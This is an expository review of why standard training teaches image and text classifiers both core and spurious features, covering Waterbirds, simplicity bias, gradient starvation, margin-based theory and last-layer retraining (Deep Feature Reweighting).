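# Why standard training teaches neural networks both core and spurious features, and how far theory explains it

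## What core and spurious features are, and what needs explaining

An image classifier assigns each picture one of a fixed set of labels. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are large functions with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training runs the network on labelled examples and adjusts the parameters a little at a time until the outputs match the labels. Any pattern that goes with the label in the examples helps to produce a match, even if it has nothing to do with what the label means. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) cites a case in which networks trained to recognise pneumonia on chest X-rays relied on metal tokens specific to particular hospitals.

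A core feature is a property of the input that determines the label wherever people use the classifier, such as the signs of disease in the lung. (Some papers call it a signal feature or an invariant feature.) A spurious feature, such as the metal token, agrees with the label on most training examples but does not determine it. Researchers have known for years that networks trained in the ordinary way often predict from the spurious feature. They later found, with some surprise, that the same networks often learn the core feature too, but give it too little weight.

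### The Waterbirds dataset

Much of the evidence comes from one small dataset. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of an existing photograph collection and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The classifier must label each bird as a waterbird (a seabird or waterfowl) or a landbird (anything else). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The bird is the core feature, and the background is the spurious one.

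Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups.

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Does the background point to the right label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | Yes (majority) |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | No (minority) |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | No (minority) |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | Yes (majority) |

Some papers assign these sizes to the wrong groups. Kirichenko and colleagues give 3,498 as the number of waterbirds on water and 56 as the number of landbirds on water, and *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) has the same swap. Readers can't detect the error from the percentages, because the 95-to-5 split holds under either assignment. But in the original description, Sagawa and colleagues name waterbirds on land as the smallest group, with 56 images. If 56 images are 5% of the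 waterbirds, there are about 1,100 waterbirds, so 1,057 must be the number of waterbirds on water, and the two remaining numbers belong to the landbirds. *Mind the GAP* (2024) and *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) both assign the sizes this way.

The minority groups contain 184 + 56 = 240 of the 4,795 training images, so the minority share, ε, is almost exactly 0.05. A smaller ε means a stronger spurious correlation. In papers, a "95% correlation" means ε = 0.05.

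A classifier that identifies the background perfectly and ignores the bird would label all 4,555 majority images correctly and all 240 minority images wrongly. Its average accuracy would be 95%, and its accuracy on each minority group would be 0%. The average depends on how the groups are weighted. In the test set, half of each class appears on each background, so a plain average would give this classifier 50%. Sagawa and colleagues instead weight each group by its share of the training set, which gives 95%, and later work mostly does the same. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest test accuracy over all the groups, doesn't depend on these weights. It also reveals failures that the average hides. For example, a classifier could get every waterbird on land wrong and lose only 1.2 points of weighted average accuracy.

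A single ε describes some benchmarks badly. One is CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces often used in this research. The task is to predict whether a person is blond, and gender is the spurious feature. Gender is heavily skewed in only one class: just 1,387 of the 24,267 blond training faces are men, while the faces that are not blond divide almost evenly between women and men. As a result, the rule "women are blond, men are not" is right on only 55% of the training set.

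### What standard training does

For each training example x, the network computes a score, f(x), and predicts a class from its sign, such as waterbird if the score is positive and landbird if it is negative. The true label y is +1 or −1, and the margin is m = y·f(x). A positive margin means the prediction is correct, and a larger positive margin means it is more confident. The logistic loss turns the margin into a penalty, log(1 + e^(−m)), which is 0.69 at a margin of 0, under 0.01 at a margin of 5, and about 5 at a margin of −5.

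Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard way of training, adjusts the network's parameters to minimise the average of this penalty over the training set. Every image counts equally, so the 56 waterbirds on land carry about one-eightieth of the total weight. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly draws a small random batch of examples, computes how the batch's average loss would change with each parameter, and moves every parameter a short step in the direction that lowers the loss. An example with a large positive margin barely affects the step, because its loss curve is nearly flat there.

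Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on Waterbirds in this way, starting from weights pretrained on ordinary photographs. After one pass through the data, its average test accuracy was 93.8% and its worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, which is close to what the background alone would give. After 300 passes, the network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Its average test accuracy had risen to 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was still only 60.0%.

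### Present, encoded and used

"The network has learned the feature" can mean several things, and the disputes in later sections often depend on which of these an experiment measured.

A feature is present in an image if the image contains enough information to determine the feature's value. This depends only on the data, so a bird visible in a photograph is present regardless of what any network does with it.

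Whether a feature is encoded depends on the network's representation, the list of numbers that all the layers except the last compute from the picture. The last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of these numbers. A feature is linearly decodable if some choice of weights, not necessarily the network's own, would predict it accurately from the representation. The usual test is to freeze the network, fit a fresh linear classifier to its representations of new images, and measure the classifier's accuracy. The images for fitting should come in equal numbers from all four groups, because on data with the original skew the classifier could reach 95% by picking up the background, whether or not the bird was encoded. Encoding comes in degrees, so 95% accuracy indicates stronger encoding than 85%.

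A network uses a feature if changing the feature changes the network's output. Suppose the representation contained two numbers, b for the bird (+1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird) and s for the background (+1 for water, −1 for land), and the last layer computed b + 3s. A waterbird on land would score 1 − 3 = −2, so the network would classify it as a landbird. It would misclassify every minority image, where bird and background disagree, although b encodes the bird perfectly. On a blank background, where s = 0, the same weights would classify every bird correctly. The bird therefore contributes to the score, but the background outweighs it when the two disagree. Real networks can behave similarly. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the scores of a network trained on Waterbirds are close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone.

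*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) traces poor worst-group performance to two separate causes: a poor representation of the core feature, or a last layer that gives a good representation too little weight. Worst-group accuracy alone therefore cannot show whether a network lacks the core feature.

### Why does training pick up the spurious feature?

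On Waterbirds, the bird predicts the label every time and the background predicts it 95% of the time, so one might expect a procedure that minimises prediction error to rely on the bird rather than the background. A short calculation makes this expectation more precise.

The loss function does not favor the background over the core feature. Let the score be k·y + c·a, where y is the label, a is +1 for a water background and −1 for land, and k and c are the weights on the core and the spurious feature. The label stands in for the core feature because the two always agree. When both weights are zero, the slope of the average logistic loss is −0.5 in the direction of k and −0.5·(1 − 2ε) = −0.45 in the direction of c, so gradient descent starting there would at first raise k slightly faster than c. The core feature can also bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, while the background alone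 can never bring it below 0.199.

The calculation assumes that the network already has both features, whereas a real network receives pixels and must learn to detect wings and waves. One candidate explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient-trained networks to learn simple predictive features before, or instead of, complex ones. It is hard to measure how much simpler a lake is than a duck, so theorists often study artificial tasks whose complexity can be measured precisely, such as XOR, in which the label depends on the product of two ±1 inputs.

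Waterbirds fits the simplicity explanation less well than one might think. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a network to classify the background, which made the bird the spurious feature. The same feature can therefore be core in one task and spurious in another. If backgrounds were simply easier to learn, the bird should have done almost no harm in this reversed task. But worst-group accuracy was 77.4%, not much better than the 73.8% on the usual task. Both networks were pretrained on ordinary photographs, however, and features for birds and backgrounds may have been equally available from the start, so the result is weak evidence about networks trained from scratch.

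*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) proposes an explanation based on memorisation. A large enough network can fit any training image by memorising details unique to it. A network that relies on the background has to memorise the 240 minority images, while one that relies on the bird has to memorise every image whose bird it cannot recognise, which may be more than 240. On this account, training tends towards the solution that requires less memorisation. The core feature determines the label, but the evidence for it in the pixels can be noisier than the evidence for the background, so the version of it that the network can extract may not be the better predictor. The paper's simulations used logistic regression on random features, trained with extra weight on the minority groups, so the argument applies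 to ordinary training of a deep network only by analogy.

### Why does training still learn the core feature?

If the network learns only the background early in training, k is still zero in the calculation above, and the loss is lowest when c is log((1 − ε)/ε), about 2.9. At that point, using the background alone has reduced the average loss by 71%, from 0.693 to 0.199. Most images have comfortable margins and hardly affect the next step. It would not be surprising if learning nearly stopped there and the network never encoded the bird.

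The remaining loss still pushes training towards the core feature, because three-quarters of it falls on the minority images, where only the bird predicts the label correctly. The slope in the direction of k is now −2ε(1 − ε) = −0.095, about a fifth of its starting value. At ε = 0.01 it would be 4% of its starting value, and it vanishes as ε approaches zero. This suggests the answer should depend heavily on how strong the correlation is and how long training continues.

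This is not an explanation, for the same reason as before. A slope towards a ready-made feature does not guarantee that a network will build that feature from pixels. The minority images are also the main reason to learn the bird, and the network can instead bring their loss to zero by memorising them. The 60% worst-group accuracy alongside perfect training accuracy suggests that some memorisation happens.

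Some of the apparent learning may also have happened before the network was trained on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fitted a new last layer for the Waterbirds task without training the rest of the network on Waterbirds. It reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy, compared with 92.9% when the whole network was first trained on Waterbirds. Most of the network's representation of the bird was therefore there before it was trained on Waterbirds, so the dataset is weak evidence about what ERM teaches.

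These questions matter in practice because a popular repair for such classifiers, last-layer retraining, keeps the representation and fits only new last-layer weights. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), the version that Kirichenko and colleagues proposed, fits them on held-out data with equal numbers of examples from each group. New weights can turn b + 3s into b, but only if the earlier layers kept the information about the bird. The method therefore relies on the feature-learning assumption, which is that ERM leaves the core feature linearly decodable even when the network predicts from the spurious one. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, call this a highly nontrivial condition that still lacks theoretical justification. Without a theory, someone with a new dataset and a strong spurious correlation cannot tell beforehand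 whether a new last layer will be enough, and has to collect group-balanced data to find out.

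## 2020–2021: The case that simple features crowd out complex ones

Four papers that first appeared in 2020 studied why networks come to depend on an easy feature when a better one is available. Some of their results suggested that the better feature might never form, or might fade during training. So a researcher at the time who saw a network classifying birds by the background had good reason to doubt that it had also learned features of the bird.

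### Networks that ignored every complex feature

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest linear pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. A linear feature needs one piece, because positive examples lie above zero and negative ones below. In what they called a slab feature, the classes alternate along the line. A 3-slab feature has negatives in the middle and positives on both sides, so it needs two pieces, and a 5-slab feature needs four.

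Shah and colleagues' main synthetic dataset had 50 features, one linear and 49 with five slabs, and each of them determined the label on its own. To find out which features a trained network used, they scrambled a feature in the test data by replacing its value in each example with a random draw unrelated to the label, leaving the other features unchanged. They then measured the AUC, which summarizes how well the network's scores separate the two classes (1.0 is perfect, and 0.5 here means guessing). In six networks of three different types, scrambling the linear feature lowered the AUC to between 0.49 and 0.51, while scrambling all 49 slab features at once left it at 1.00. Scrambling the slab features also hardly changed the distribution of the scores, so the networks did not become less confident.

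The networks were capable of learning the slabs. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear feature, the same kinds of network learned them to 100% accuracy from the same number of examples. Raising the number of complex features to 249, changing the optimiser and adding common forms of regularisation made no difference.

The best-known version of the experiment uses the MNIST-CIFAR dataset, in which each image joins a handwritten digit from MNIST to a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10. One class pairs the digit zero with a car, and the other pairs the digit one with a truck, so either half determines the label. Shah and colleagues trained four standard image networks on 50,000 such images. Scrambling the digits lowered the AUC to between 0.50 and 0.53, while scrambling the photographs left it at 1.00. The photographs were learnable too, since GoogLeNet, one of the four networks, reached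 95.4% accuracy at telling cars from trucks without the digits.

In those datasets the simple feature is always right. Shah and colleagues also built one in which the linear feature is right only 95% of the time (ε = 0.05, as in Waterbirds) while many 7-slab features are always right. They searched extensively over training settings, but the networks still reached only about 95% test accuracy, and scrambling the linear feature reduced this to 50%. Training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so the networks had fitted most of the examples that the linear feature gets wrong, presumably by memorising them. This is probably the most worrying result in the paper for anyone who hopes that a few minority examples will make a network learn the core feature.

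The paper also includes a theorem about a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one linear feature, one 3-slab feature and d − 2 noise coordinates. After a constant number of gradient steps, the network classifies almost perfectly. By then, its hidden weights on the linear feature are roughly √d times as large as those on the slab feature, which have barely moved from their random starting values.

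Shah and colleagues hypothesized that spurious features tend to be the simple ones, which would link simplicity bias to spurious correlations. This is hard to check on photographs. According to *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023), demonstrations of simplicity bias had relied on semi-synthetic data because there was no general definition of a feature.

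### Features that fade during training

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, studied which features a network encodes, whereas scrambling shows which ones it uses. They measured how well each feature could be linearly decoded from a network's upper layers before and after training.

Each of their images showed a shape with a texture and a colour, with ten options for each. Colour could be decoded perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an older image network. Shape was harder to decode, and texture was the hardest. Training the network on one feature made that feature easier to decode and the irrelevant ones harder, although they could still be decoded with above-chance accuracy.

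Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks on data in which two features each predicted the label perfectly, as in MNIST-CIFAR. One feature was always much more decodable than the other after training. Colour was more decodable than shape, and shape more than texture, which was also the order in untrained networks. In some layers of AlexNet, training even made the less decodable feature harder to decode than it had been before, although that feature alone would have been enough to solve the task.

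Hermann and Lampinen got their starkest result with a small fully connected network and 32-bit inputs. Half of the bits carried an easy feature that a linear rule can extract, and the other half carried a hard one that requires computing an XOR. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy one did. When the easy feature matched 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more than on the hard one, although the hard one was the better predictor. The hard feature could be reliably decoded only when the network was using it, and nonlinear decoders did not recover it much better than linear ones.

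That result is direct evidence against the feature-learning assumption. If it held in general, last-layer retraining would fail in the cases where people need it. But the experiment used only 256 training examples, and neither feature always determined the label, so the hard feature is not quite a core feature in the sense used here. In the image experiments, the suppressed features often remained partly decodable. Hermann and Lampinen cautiously concluded that practitioners should not assume a network will use, or even represent, every feature that bears on the label.

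### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation may explain why a network that can learn the slabs stops before it gets to them. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) coined the term in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, for a setting where frequent features slow down the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) developed the idea for features of unequal strength in *Gradient Starvation*. The mechanism comes from the shape of the logistic loss, as an example with two features shows.

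Suppose that ε = 0, so the background always agrees with the label y. Let the score be c·y + k·(r·y), where c is the weight on the background, k is the weight on the bird, and r = 0.1 because the bird's signal is ten times weaker. The margin is then m = c + r·k. The slopes of the logistic loss are

- −(1 − σ(m)) in the direction of c,
- −r·(1 − σ(m)) in the direction of k,

where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) is the sigmoid function. Both slopes contain the factor 1 − σ(m), which is the example's gradient weight. As the background raises the margin, it shrinks this factor for the bird too.

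The table shows gradient descent with very small steps, starting from c = k = 0. The last column gives the value k would reach in the same training time if there were no background.

| Margin | Gradient weight, 1 − σ(m) | Bird weight k | k without the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.40 | 2.66 |

At a margin of 4, the gradient weight is below 4% of its starting value, and the bird has less than a sixth of the weight it would otherwise have had. Growth never stops, but it becomes very slow. Going from a margin of 4 to 6 takes about six times as long as all the training before it, and k rises only to 0.59.

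This does not happen to minority examples. If c is about 4, an image whose background points to the wrong label has a margin of about −4 and a gradient weight of 0.98, about 55 times that of a majority image. Starvation is therefore most severe when ε is exactly zero.

The example shows slow learning, whereas the theorem of Pezeshki and colleagues concerns where training ends. They added weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and proved that for two weakly coupled features, strengthening the stronger one lowers the network's final response to the weaker one. The example is too simple to be a case of their theorem, but it behaves the same way with a penalty of (λ/2)(c² + k²). Training then settles where λk = r·(1 − σ(m)), so a stronger background increases the margin m and makes k permanently smaller.

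The proof assumes the network is so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its parameters. The available features are then directions fixed by the random starting weights, and training only changes how much the output depends on each one. The theorem therefore describes how a network uses features it already has, and doesn't establish whether it would learn them from pixels.

Pezeshki and colleagues also trained a network with 500 hidden units on two classes of points in the plane. When no straight line separated the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points just enough for a straight line to separate the classes, the network used only one coordinate. Longer training and the usual regularisers did not restore the curved boundary, but replacing the penalty on the weights with a penalty on the size of the scores did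 restore it.

### When the core feature is perfect and simple

These explanations all require the core feature to be weaker or harder to learn than the spurious one. Others rely on noise in the core feature. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) asked whether standard training would still fail without either condition. They defined a class of easy tasks in which the core feature always determines the label, a linear boundary on that feature is enough to separate the classes, and the spurious feature is a separate input with two values. Linear classifiers still failed. In one task, the classifier had to sort digits into low and high, with an added input representing background colour. The more strongly colour correlated with the label in training, the lower the accuracy when Nagarajan and colleagues reversed the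 colours at test time.

A classifier's use of the background is harder to explain than it looks. In a simplified task, the core feature and the background are each ±1, and the four training points cover every combination. The max-margin classifier uses the smallest weights that give every training point a margin of at least 1. A core weight of 1 is enough for all four points. Any weight on the background would raise the margin on two points and lower it on the other two, so the classifier ignores the background at every ε above zero. Real data must have some property that this example lacks, and Nagarajan and colleagues identified two candidates.

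They called the first a geometric skew. Real digits vary, and some are much harder to classify than others. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the weights needed to give every image a margin of 1 grew with the number of images. (Nagarajan and colleagues observed this and suspected that larger samples contain more hard cases, but did not prove it.) Let W_all be the size of the core weights needed to fit the whole training set, and W_min the size needed for the minority images alone. W_min is much smaller, because there are few minority images. A classifier can therefore save on weights by letting the background carry the majority and using the core feature mostly for the minority. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the background weight w in the max-margin classifier satisfies

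1 − 2·√(W_min/W_all) ≤ w ≤ W_all/W_min − 1.

If W_min is a sixteenth of W_all, w is at least 0.5. Reversing the background then reduces the margin by at least 1, which is the entire margin of the hardest images. If W_min is 90% of W_all, w is at most 0.11 and the reversal does little harm. A smaller ε means fewer minority images and a smaller W_min. The argument resembles the memorisation account of Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, but it holds even when the core feature is free of noise.

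The other candidate, a statistical skew, appears even on the four points, because nobody trains for an infinite time. With the exponential loss e^(−m), which behaves much like the logistic loss at large margins, the average loss is

(1 − ε)·e^(−k−c) + ε·e^(−k+c).

Both terms contain the factor e^(−k), so the best background weight is c = ½·log((1 − ε)/ε) for every k. At ε = 0.05, this is 1.47. Gradient descent brings c to this value early and keeps it there, while the core weight k continues to grow as the logarithm of training time. The ratio c/k is about 0.24 at time 1,000 and about 0.11 at time 1,000,000, so training a thousand times longer only roughly halves the classifier's relative reliance on the background. Nagarajan and colleagues proved a similar bound for all their easy tasks without a geometric skew, with the background's share falling in proportion to 1/log t, and more slowly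 when ε is smaller.

To isolate this effect in real networks, the researchers made two copies of a set of images, one in which the spurious feature agreed with the label and one in which it disagreed. They then duplicated the agreeing copy until it outnumbered the other by ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so the geometry stays the same. Networks trained on this unbalanced set still depended more on the spurious feature than networks trained on the balanced one, for both digits and photographs.

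A statistical skew alone causes only a mild failure. On the four points, k stays larger than c throughout, so the classifier never gets a minority point wrong. It makes errors only if the background is stronger at test time or the core feature is weak in some images. Neither skew crowds out the core feature, which is an input to the classifier from the start and must keep a substantial weight for the classifier to fit the minority. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore explained how a network can depend on the background even when it has learned the bird, which makes their account easier to reconcile with last-layer retraining than the other three.

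### What perfect correlation leaves open

MNIST-CIFAR became a standard illustration of simplicity bias, but it is an extreme case. With ε = 0 there is no minority group, so a network that relies on the digit already classifies the images correctly, and using the photograph as well could only increase its margin.

Shah and colleagues also judged their trained image networks by their outputs, which show what a network uses but not what it encodes. The noisy version of the slab data, with ε = 0.05, addresses the first concern but not this one. The theorem does describe the network's internals, but only after a few gradient steps. Determining whether a network encodes the half of the image it ignores requires decoding that half from the representation, as researchers did in 2022 with similar two-part images.

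The doctoral thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) applied both kinds of test to MNIST-CIFAR. Yunis trained a four-layer fully connected network, then replaced one half of each test image with the same half of an image from the other class. After ordinary training, swapping the digits produced nearly 100% error, while swapping the photographs had almost no effect. Training with Muon, a newer optimiser that gives more weight to less prominent directions in the gradient, did not make the network use the photographs either. The original finding about which features the network uses therefore still holds.

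Yunis got networks to use the photographs by retraining repeatedly. After each round, he found the three most prominent directions in each of that network's weight matrices, except the last layer's, and prevented later networks from using them. In the late rounds, swapping the photographs produced errors above 60%.

He also fitted linear classifiers to the middle layers of five networks together, to separate cars from trucks. The accuracy was 65.1% for networks from early rounds and 69.3% for networks from late ones, against 50% for guessing. The early figure is weak evidence that networks whose outputs ignore the photographs still encode something about them, because the early group pools several rounds, including some of the modified training. Yunis also warned that the absolute figures are probably too high, since the classifier was nearly as large as the original network. The 65.1% may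 have little or nothing to do with training, because Hermann and Lampinen had found that untrained networks can already reveal a good deal about an image, and Yunis reported no figure for an untrained network.

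## 2022: Core features found inside networks that ignore them

The 2020 experiments mostly measured which features a network uses. In 2022, two research groups independently took networks that failed when backgrounds or styles changed, froze every layer except the last, and tested how well a newly trained last layer performed. Both groups found that the frozen layers held much more useful information than the networks' predictions had suggested.

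### Birds without backgrounds

Kirichenko and colleagues first removed every minority image from the Waterbirds training set, leaving all the waterbirds on water and all the landbirds on land (ε = 0). They then trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on the remaining images. Its worst-group accuracy on ordinary test images was 38.4%. When they showed the same network the same birds on a plain grey background, without changing its last layer, its accuracy on the worse of the two bird types was 94%.

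The table gives worst-group accuracy for this network and for three others with different training images.

| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background unrelated to the bird (ε = 0.5) | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Usual correlation (ε = 0.05) | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| No minority images (ε = 0) | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The correlation strongly affects the first column of results but barely affects the second. We would expect this from a score like b + 3s, where the bird still counts but the background outweighs it. The reversed task, with the background as the core feature, gave a similar result at ε = 0, with worst-group accuracy of 36.1% on ordinary images and 92.7% on backgrounds without birds.

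The network in the last row was trained only on grey backgrounds, so it could not have learned that water goes with waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy on ordinary images was still only 75.2%. Some of the errors on ordinary images may therefore come from unfamiliar clutter around the bird rather than from a learned correlation.

### Deep Feature Reweighting

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) finds new last-layer weights in five steps.

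1. Train the network by ERM on the whole training set. This step needs no group labels.
2. Discard the last layer. Run held-out examples through the rest of the network and record the representation z of each one, which for a ResNet-50 is a list of 2,048 numbers. Rescale each of these numbers to have mean zero and standard deviation one.
3. Build a group-balanced set by keeping every held-out example from the smallest group and drawing the same number at random from each of the others. In the Waterbirds validation set, the smallest groups have 133 images, so the balanced set has 4 × 133 = 532.
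4. Fit a logistic regression to the balanced set with an L1 penalty. This means choosing weights w and an offset b for the score w·z + b so as to minimise the total logistic loss plus λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The penalty sets many of the weights to exactly zero. To choose λ, fit on half of the held-out data and measure worst-group accuracy on the other half, then refit on all of it.
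5. Repeat the fit ten times with different random balanced subsets, and average the ten sets of weights.

The L1 penalty helps because there are about four times as many weights as examples. On Waterbirds, it raised Kirichenko and colleagues' worst-group accuracy from 87.7% to 92.9%. Averaging mattered more on CelebA, where one fit gave about 85% and the average of three gave 88.6%.

The last layer also works better when it is fitted to images the network has not trained on. When Kirichenko and colleagues took the balanced set from the network's training images, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 88.3% to 80.7%. It was 89.0% when they instead left all 1,387 blond men out of the network's own training and saved them for fitting the last layer. In plots of the Waterbirds representations, minority images from the training set occupied a different region from new minority images. This may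 be why weights fitted to the training images do not carry over well to new ones, and it is what one would expect if the network had memorised some of the training images.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared DFR with ERM and with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced together with Waterbirds. Group DRO trains the whole network to reduce the loss of the worst group, so it needs a group label for every training example, whereas DFR needs them only for the held-out data.

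Two of the four benchmarks use text. In MultiNLI, the classifier predicts whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" are the spurious feature, because they are common in contradictions. In CivilComments, the classifier detects toxic comments, and the spurious feature is the mention of a group such as women or Muslims. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

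| Dataset | ERM | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

DFR roughly matched group DRO on three datasets and fell three points short on MultiNLI. It also lowered average accuracy, by about four points on Waterbirds and CelebA, five on CivilComments and less than one on MultiNLI. Such a drop is hard to avoid, since the average gives most weight to the majority groups, where the spurious feature helps.

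A network's worst-group accuracy before DFR was a poor predictor of how well DFR would work. Across eight training settings on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before DFR and from 88.0% to 93.1% after it. The setting that had 24.1% before DFR had 88.0% after it.

### What the repair assumes

DFR depends on more than the presence of some information about the bird in the representation. Write φ(x) for the representation of an image x. The feature-learning assumption then has three parts:

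- **The core feature is linearly decodable.** There is a set of weights w for which the margin y·(w·φ(x)) is positive on nearly all images in every group.
- **The spurious feature has cost little.** The best weights are nearly as accurate as they would be on the representation of a network trained without the spurious feature.
- **A small balanced set is enough to find the weights.** Otherwise, someone who could collect enough balanced data to fit the last layer might as well train the whole network on it.

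Each part can fail while the others hold or nearly hold. A representation that copied the pixels would keep all the information about the bird, but a linear classifier could not extract it. A representation might allow 85% accuracy where training without the spurious feature would have allowed 95%. Or the information might be spread over thousands of coordinates, each holding very little, so that good weights exist but finding them requires far more than 532 images.

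The assumption, as DFR uses it, does not depend on how the core feature got into the representation. This is the main reason to doubt that we can learn much about ERM from the benchmark results. All four benchmark networks started from pretrained weights, the image networks from ImageNet and the text networks from books and Wikipedia, so ERM may only have had to preserve a core feature that was already there.

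Even without pretraining, a network's random initial weights turn the pixels into many nonlinear features, and a linear classifier can sometimes decode a lot of information from them. For example, Hermann and Lampinen decoded colour perfectly from an untrained AlexNet. Showing that ERM teaches the core feature therefore requires comparing the trained network with one that had no opportunity to learn the feature from the task.

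### Networks trained from scratch

Kirichenko and colleagues ran this comparison on two-part images like those of Shah and colleagues, which they called Dominoes. The top half of each image is a handwritten zero or one, which serves as the spurious feature. The bottom half is the core feature and always determines the label. They made three versions, with different bottom halves:

- a handwritten seven or nine (MNIST-MNIST),
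- a picture of a coat or a dress (MNIST-Fashion),
- a photograph of a car or a truck (MNIST-CIFAR).

For each version, they trained a ResNet-20, a small image network, from random weights at ε = 0, 0.01 and 0.05.

Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the network's representations of group-balanced held-out images, then measured the regression's worst-group accuracy on complete test images. Blanking out the digit, as they had done with the backgrounds, would have been an unreliable test. A one has fewer white pixels than a zero, so the network might treat an empty top half as a one and still decide from that half alone.

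At ε = 0, all three networks had 0% worst-group accuracy. Their predictions depended on the digit alone, as Shah and colleagues had found. Decoding still gave high accuracy on MNIST-MNIST and MNIST-Fashion, but it largely failed on MNIST-CIFAR. At ε = 0.01 and 0.05, decoding accuracy on all three versions was close to that of a network trained and tested on the core half alone.

The control experiment changes the interpretation of the ε = 0 results. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the top digits alone, without the core half of the images, and then fitted a last layer on the complete images.

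| Dataset | Decoding from the digit-only network | Decoding after training on both halves, ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-MNIST | 92.5% | 99% |
| MNIST-Fashion | 92.1% | About the same |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 61.4% | About the same |

A network that had learned only to tell zeros from ones could thus separate coats from dresses with 92.1% worst-group accuracy, once it had a new last layer. This works because a convolutional network applies the same filters all over the image, so edge detectors that it learned from digits also respond to the outlines of clothes. The high decoding accuracy on MNIST-Fashion at ε = 0 is therefore not evidence that training taught the network about clothes. Of the three versions, only MNIST-MNIST shows a clear gain from training on the core half when the correlation is perfect.

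The evidence is much stronger when there are some minority images. At ε = 0.01 and 0.05, decoding beat the control on every version, including MNIST-CIFAR. This fits the gradient starvation account, in which starvation is most severe at ε = 0. It also suggests that the result on slab features, where networks ignored the complex features even at ε = 0.05, does not hold for every kind of data.

In a second experiment, decoding declined as the correlation got stronger. The ColorMNIST task is to sort handwritten digits into five classes (zero or one, two or three, and so on), and each class has a colour that goes with it in most training images. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small convolutional network from scratch and measured its worst-group accuracy before and after DFR. With no correlation between colour and class, ERM reached 94.5%.

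| ε | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 0.1 | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 0.05 | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 0.005 | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 0 | 0.0% | 77.3% |

Down to ε = 0.05, the core feature remained almost as decodable as in a network trained without the correlation. At ε = 0.005 the gap was about 14 points, so the claim that the spurious feature barely reduces decodability no longer held. The 77.3% at ε = 0 is above the 20% expected from guessing, but it is hard to interpret without a figure for an untrained network, whose random features might already separate the digits fairly well.

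On the real benchmarks, the answer depends on the dataset. The next table shows worst-group accuracy after DFR for three kinds of representation.

| What the network was trained on | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The benchmark only, from random weights | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet, then the benchmark | 92.9% | 88.3% |

Without pretraining, DFR barely beat guessing on Waterbirds, so its success there depends heavily on ImageNet pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues attributed the failure to the small training set, which has fewer than 5,000 images. A network trained from scratch on so few images might have done badly even if bird type and background had been uncorrelated, so the failure does not show that the background kept the network from learning about the bird.

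On CelebA, which has about 163,000 training images, a network trained from scratch did nearly as well as one pretrained on ImageNet. DFR raised its worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%. This is the strongest result of 2022 for the view that ERM itself can teach the core feature on real photographs. However, the core feature here is hair colour, which may be easy to decode even from an untrained network. The 73.1% from ImageNet features suggests that the task is not trivial for a linear classifier, but it doesn't measure how well one would do on features from random weights.

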